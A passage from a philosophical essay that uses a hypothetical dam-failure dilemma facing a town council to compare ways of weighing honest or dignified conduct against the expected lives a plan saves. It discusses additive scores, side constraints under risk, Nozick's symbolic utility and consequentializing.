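No participant in these experiments had to choose among plans that would almost certainly fail. The bypass operation succeeds 92 percent of the time, and the lowest chance of success in Baron and Hershey's gambles is one in ten, 50 times the dam's chance with steady repair. The studies of effort hold the result fixed, so participants never had to give up any chance of success to reward good conduct. In the charity experiments, the money would reach the victims whether people ran or had a picnic, provided the runners finished.

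A better test could use the dam. Researchers could offer one plan that saves ten more lives on average and another that involves more honest or more demanding work, then vary the chance that the dam holds from 0.1 to 50 percent while keeping that average difference the same. Participants would say which plan the council should choose and, separately, what they thought of the people who carried it out. If more participants chose the second plan as the odds got worse, they might be treating a small chance as no chance, since the first plan would still save ten more lives on average. To find out, the researchers could tell some participants the expected number of survivors under each plan and see whether the preference remained.

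## Weighing conduct against the chance of success

To answer such a question, people have to compare honest work with lives. The simplest way is to give a plan's conduct a value in lives and add it to the lives the plan saves on average:

Score = (p₁ − p₀) × V + D

The first term is the plan's expected gain in lives, as in the maximising rule, and D is the plan's conduct value. Evacuation saves five people without changing the dam's chance of holding, so its first term is five lives.

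### Adding conduct to lives

Under this additive rule, telling the truth beats steady repair only if its conduct value is more than ten lives higher than repair's, because repair saves ten lives on average.

As an invented example, suppose the council assigns a conduct value of 6 to telling the truth, 3 to evacuation and 1 to repair. It assigns −2 to the untested scheme because adopting it would mean announcing a chance of success that the council doesn't believe. Repair then scores 11, evacuation 8, telling the truth 6 and the scheme −7.

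The council can check the value it gave to telling the truth by dividing it among the residents. Six lives shared among 10,000 people is equivalent to a 1 in 1,700 risk of death for each person, so the council could ask whether a resident would accept that much extra risk in return for being told the truth. For telling the truth to be better than repair, residents would have to accept a risk of more than about 1 in 900, which some might. The check doesn't count any value honesty has apart from the residents' wish to know.

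Conduct matters more when a plan can barely improve the chance of success. If repair raised the dam's chance of holding by only 0.01 percentage points, it would save one life on average and score 2, so telling the truth would score higher. If repair added nothing, the choice would depend only on conduct.

A larger V has the opposite effect. With the original gain of 0.1 points, the truth scores higher in towns of fewer than 5,000 people and repair scores higher in larger ones. If 10¹⁶ future lives depended on the dam, repair would score higher with a gain of just 1 in 2 quadrillion. If V has no upper limit, the rule leads to fanaticism, because a large enough V outweighs any fixed difference in conduct.

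The conduct value, D, might also grow with the number of people involved, since lying to 10,000 people could be 10,000 wrongs. If V and D both grow in proportion to the population, the size of the town doesn't affect the comparison. But if future lives count, V grows faster than D, because nobody can lie to people who don't exist yet.

### Putting one standard first

Some people refuse to trade conduct for a better chance of success. They could rank plans by conduct and use the chance of success only to break ties. The council would then choose to tell the truth, because that plan has the highest conduct value, 6. But under this rule, the council would also hire a slightly more courteous contractor over one who was certain to save the whole town.

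It could avoid this by ignoring small differences in conduct, but then its preferences may form a cycle. Suppose it treats conduct values as equal when they differ by less than four. It then prefers repair to evacuation, because their conduct counts as equal and repair saves more lives. It prefers evacuation to the truth for the same reason. But it prefers the truth to repair, because the truth's conduct value is five higher.

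The reverse rule puts success first and uses conduct to break ties. It suits someone who thinks dignified conduct matters only when it doesn't lower the chance of success. But exact ties are rare. Under this rule, the council would have to tell a lie that raised the dam's chance of holding by one in a billion, which would save a hundred-thousandth of a life on average.

Rounding such tiny gains to zero would create more ties, but the gains can add up. A hundred honest choices that each lowered the chance of success by 0.001 percentage points would together reduce it as much as abandoning the repairs would.

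The choice between telling the truth and evacuating people also depends on what counts as success. Evacuation is the better plan if success means saving lives. If success means that the dam holds, the two plans tie, since neither changes the odds of that. Judging them by conduct then favors telling the truth, and five people who could have left the valley almost certainly drown.

### Limits on what a plan may involve

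Conduct can instead set limits, and people then choose the most promising plan within them. Robert Nozick called such limits "side constraints". Brown's *Consequentialize This* (2011) illustrates them with someone who must not kill one innocent person even to stop somebody else from killing two.

If the only limit is a ban on deceiving the town, the council must reject the scheme, and it then chooses repair. Most people would probably expect a decent council to behave this way. It may try any honest plan, but it may not lie, whatever it estimates the odds to be.

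Under the rule, a plan gets no credit for conduct that is better than the limit requires, so telling the truth has no advantage for being the most honest plan. Limits can also conflict. If the council has sworn to keep the engineers' report secret and also owes the residents the truth, every plan may break one limit or the other, leaving none that the rule allows.

An absolute limit is also hard to apply under risk. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, imagine a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. Nobody knows whether he means to do it, and the only way to save the ten is to shoot him. Someone who accepts an absolute ban on killing the innocent has to decide how likely the skier's innocence must be for the ban to apply.

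If the ban applies whenever the skier might be innocent, nobody could ever shoot, because nobody is ever completely certain. The ban almost never applies if it requires certainty that the skier is innocent. A cut-off between these extremes gives an odd result when there are two skiers on two slopes. Suppose the ban applies above a 6 percent chance of innocence, and each skier independently has a 5 percent chance of being innocent. A rescuer may then shoot either one but not both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 9.75 percent.

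*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008) defends the cut-off by arguing that such bans protect people as individuals. On that view, the rescuer should consider each skier separately and can ignore the combined figure.

The same question arises for ordinary work at the dam. Suppose the repairs need 200 truck journeys, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a pedestrian. A 1 percent cut-off would permit each journey but forbid the repairs as a whole, which carry a 2 percent risk. Applying the cut-off to each resident's risk instead solves this, because each of the 10,000 residents faces a risk of only about 2 in a million. But it would also permit a plan that exposed every resident to a 1 in 1,000 risk, which would kill ten people on average, as many as the repairs save.

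Putting a price on the limit doesn't help. Let q be the chance that a plan breaks the limit and L the cost of breaking it. The plan is then worthwhile if

(p₁ − p₀) × V > q × L

If L is infinite, any risk of breaking the limit, however small, rules the plan out. If L is finite, the limit is not absolute, because a large enough V can justify a plan that is certain to break it.

Limits on lying are easier to apply than limits on killing, because a council knows whether it believes what it is announcing but can't know whether a truck will hit someone.

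### Nozick's decision value

Nozick later proposed a more elaborate sum in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, lectures from 1991 that became part of his book *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). He started from Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take one or both of two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1 million if a very accurate predictor expected the player to take only that box, and is empty otherwise.

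The money is already in place when the player chooses, so taking both boxes always gives $1,000 more than taking only the second. But taking only the second box is strong evidence that it contains the million.

Nozick noticed that people's confidence in either argument depends on the smaller sum. Few who would take both boxes for an extra $1,000 would still do so for an extra dollar, and few who would leave $1,000 behind would leave $900,000. (If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time and every dollar counts equally, someone who followed the evidence alone would leave anything under $980,000.) He concluded that both arguments have some force and that a rational person should give weight to each. To these he added a third consideration, what an act stands for:

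DV(A) = Wc × CEU(A) + We × EEU(A) + Ws × SU(A)

DV(A) is the "decision value" of act A, and the Ws are weights. Causal expected utility (CEU) is the value of what the act is likely to cause. Evidential expected utility (EEU) is the value of what it is reasonable to expect given the act, whether or not the act causes it. Symbolic utility (SU) is the value of what the act represents. A worker who turns up at the dam slightly improves its chance of holding. Her decision is also evidence that workers like her will turn up, and it may stand for loyalty to her neighbours.

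Nozick kept symbolic utility separate because it doesn't follow the rules of expected value. A one-tenth chance of reaching a goal might have all of the goal's symbolic utility, or none, instead of a tenth. A repair that will almost certainly fail could therefore symbolize devotion as fully as one that will probably work.

The meaning of an act also depends on what else the person could have done. Telling the truth and leaving a record may stand for courage when no repair is possible, but may look more like giving up if the crews could have been mending the dam. The additive rule does not account for this when it assigns each plan a fixed conduct value.

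### Whether symbols can justify anything

Symbolic utility could justify almost any plan if supporters can always find something noble for their plan to stand for. Suppose the council treats its conduct values as symbolic utilities, gives lives a weight of one and leaves out the evidential term. The truth becomes the best plan once symbolic utility has a weight above two. With a weight of three, the truth scores 18 and repair scores 13. If the scheme's author persuades the council that the scheme stands for refusing to surrender, and is worth 8 instead of −2, the scheme scores 19 and the council would adopt it, even though it halves the town's chance of survival.

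Nozick doesn't say how large the weights should be. He admits that symbolic meanings can be bad and that people have died in duels to "maintain honor". He also suggests that some drug laws survive because they symbolise reducing drug use, regardless of their actual effects. He argues that a theory of rational choice can allow for symbols, but that a separate theory would have to determine which ones deserve weight.

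He advises looking for another act whose symbolism is nearly as satisfying but that does less damage. A town that wants to show defiance could hold a ceremony on the dam while the crews continue the repairs.

Tesón (2011), in *Social Justice, Libertarianism*, objects morally to symbolic behaviour because the speaker cares more about the values being expressed than about the people who need help. The objection resembles Williams's charge of moral self-indulgence. It applies more clearly to the scheme's author than to the worker, who may be thinking only of her neighbours.

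Davis (2019), in *Symbolic Values*, replies to philosophers who regard such values as an illusion. Davis argues that their objections either prove too much or already assume that some symbols matter, and that people need symbols to show themselves and others who they are. These arguments are a reason to give symbolic utility some weight, but a council can't use them to decide whether that weight should be one or three.

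The philosopher Ian Hacking raised a different doubt in his 1994 review of the book for the London Review of Books. Compromise helps people get along, but Hacking questioned whether it is a good way for one person to clear up a confusion. He valued rational choice theory mainly because it gives groups an agreed way to reach decisions. A council could take this as a reason to vote on its weights before anyone estimates the plans' prospects, when members can't yet adjust the weights to favour a particular plan.

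### Conduct as part of the outcome

Perhaps conduct needs no separate term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains that philosophers now usually take an act's outcome to include everything that would be true if someone performed the act. The outcome of a lie then includes the fact that someone lied. If honest conduct is worth D whether or not the dam holds, and p is the chance that it holds, an honest plan has an expected value of

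p × (V + D) + (1 − p) × D = p × V + D

Subtracting the value of doing nothing, p₀ × V, gives the additive rule. Someone who uses that rule is therefore already maximising expected value, but counts more kinds of things as valuable.

Consequentialising means taking whatever a rival to consequentialism considers relevant to right and wrong and using it to rank outcomes. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that this works for any plausible theory. James Dreier had earlier proposed representing an absolute ban on breaking promises by giving broken promises a negative weight that takes priority over every other consideration.

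Brown shows that some theories can't be recast as a single ranking of outcomes that everyone should follow. Most people think Abe should keep his promise even if breaking it is the only way to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. But if a broken promise is simply a bad outcome, Abe should break his, since one broken promise is better than two.

Consequentialisers usually answer that Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so his ranking of outcomes should differ from a bystander's. His ranking may also need to change over time because, as a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains, a person must not kill now even to prevent themselves from killing later. Brown thinks that such theories replace the one good that everybody should maximise with a different one for each person.

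A theory on which every available act can be wrong, as when the council's two limits conflict, is also hard to restate as a complete ranking of outcomes. At least one outcome would have to rank best, and the act that produces it would then not be wrong.

No single ranking of results can capture a theory that allows any act whose result is close enough to the best. In Brown's example, an act is right if it produces at least 80 percent as much well-being as every alternative. When the options produce 100, 80 and 120, the one that produces 80 is wrong and the one that produces 100 is right. When the options produce 100, 80 and 60, both are right. A ranking would therefore have to put 80 below 100 in the first case and level with it in the second, which a single ranking cannot do.

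A consequentialiser could reply that 80 is a different outcome when somebody has turned down 120. This would also accommodate Nozick's point that an act's meaning depends on its alternatives. But if people can redescribe outcomes as finely as they like, "choose the best outcome" rules out very little.

Even where the translation works, it may lose the explanation of why an act is wrong. One person thinks lying is wrong because it betrays somebody's trust, and another because a world with the lie in it ranks lower. They would forbid the same lies for different reasons. Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, thinks it matters more whether we should consequentialise a theory than whether we can.

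A council also has a practical reason to keep D separate. If it reports only a single figure for the value of each plan's outcome, residents can't see how many expected lives their leaders gave up for the sake of honesty.

### Counting the same merit twice

People often praise conduct partly because it makes success more likely. If they include that benefit in D as well as in the chance of success, they count it twice. If telling the truth has the small chance, considered earlier, of bringing in outside engineers, it saves half a life on average, and that benefit belongs in the first term. If the council's conduct value of 6 already includes credit for attracting help, a total of 6.5 is too high.

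To correct this, the council can ask what value it would give to telling the truth if nothing anyone said could affect the dam. If the answer is 4, the total should be 4.5.

Nozick's formula has the same difficulty. An act is usually evidence for the results it causes, so the evidential term repeats much of the causal one. He suggests counting only the part of the evidential term that doesn't come from what the act causes, and treating symbolic utility the same way.

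Yudkowsky's dignity points can't serve as D at all, because they measure the same improvement in the odds as the first term.

### The four plans under each rule

The table uses the original conduct values and the earlier assumption that telling the truth does not affect the odds. "Success" in the last two columns means that the dam holds, and the only limit is the ban on deceiving the town.

| Plan | Expected lives gained | Conduct value | Additive rule | Nozick's sum, symbols weighted three | Conduct first | Success first | Success within limits |
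|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Steady repair | 10 | 1 | 11 (1st) | 13 (3rd) | 3rd | 1st | 1st |
| 2. Untested scheme | −5 | −2 | −7 (4th) | −11 (4th) | 4th | 4th | Ruled out |
| 3. Truth and a record | 0 | 6 | 6 (3rd) | 18 (1st) | 1st | 2nd | Tied 2nd |
| 4. Evacuation of five | 5 | 3 | 8 (2nd) | 14 (2nd) | 2nd | 3rd | Tied 2nd |

The council can reject the scheme without deciding which rule is right. It can also combine repair with telling the truth, which would save 9.5 lives on average, half a life fewer than repair alone by the earlier estimate. If the conduct values add up, the combination has a conduct value of 7 and scores 16.5 under the additive rule, more than any single plan. It then also comes first under Nozick's sum and the conduct-first rule. Repair alone still wins under the other two rules, because its chance of success is 0.005 percentage points higher. The council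 could change the result under the limited rule by requiring any plan to include telling people the odds.
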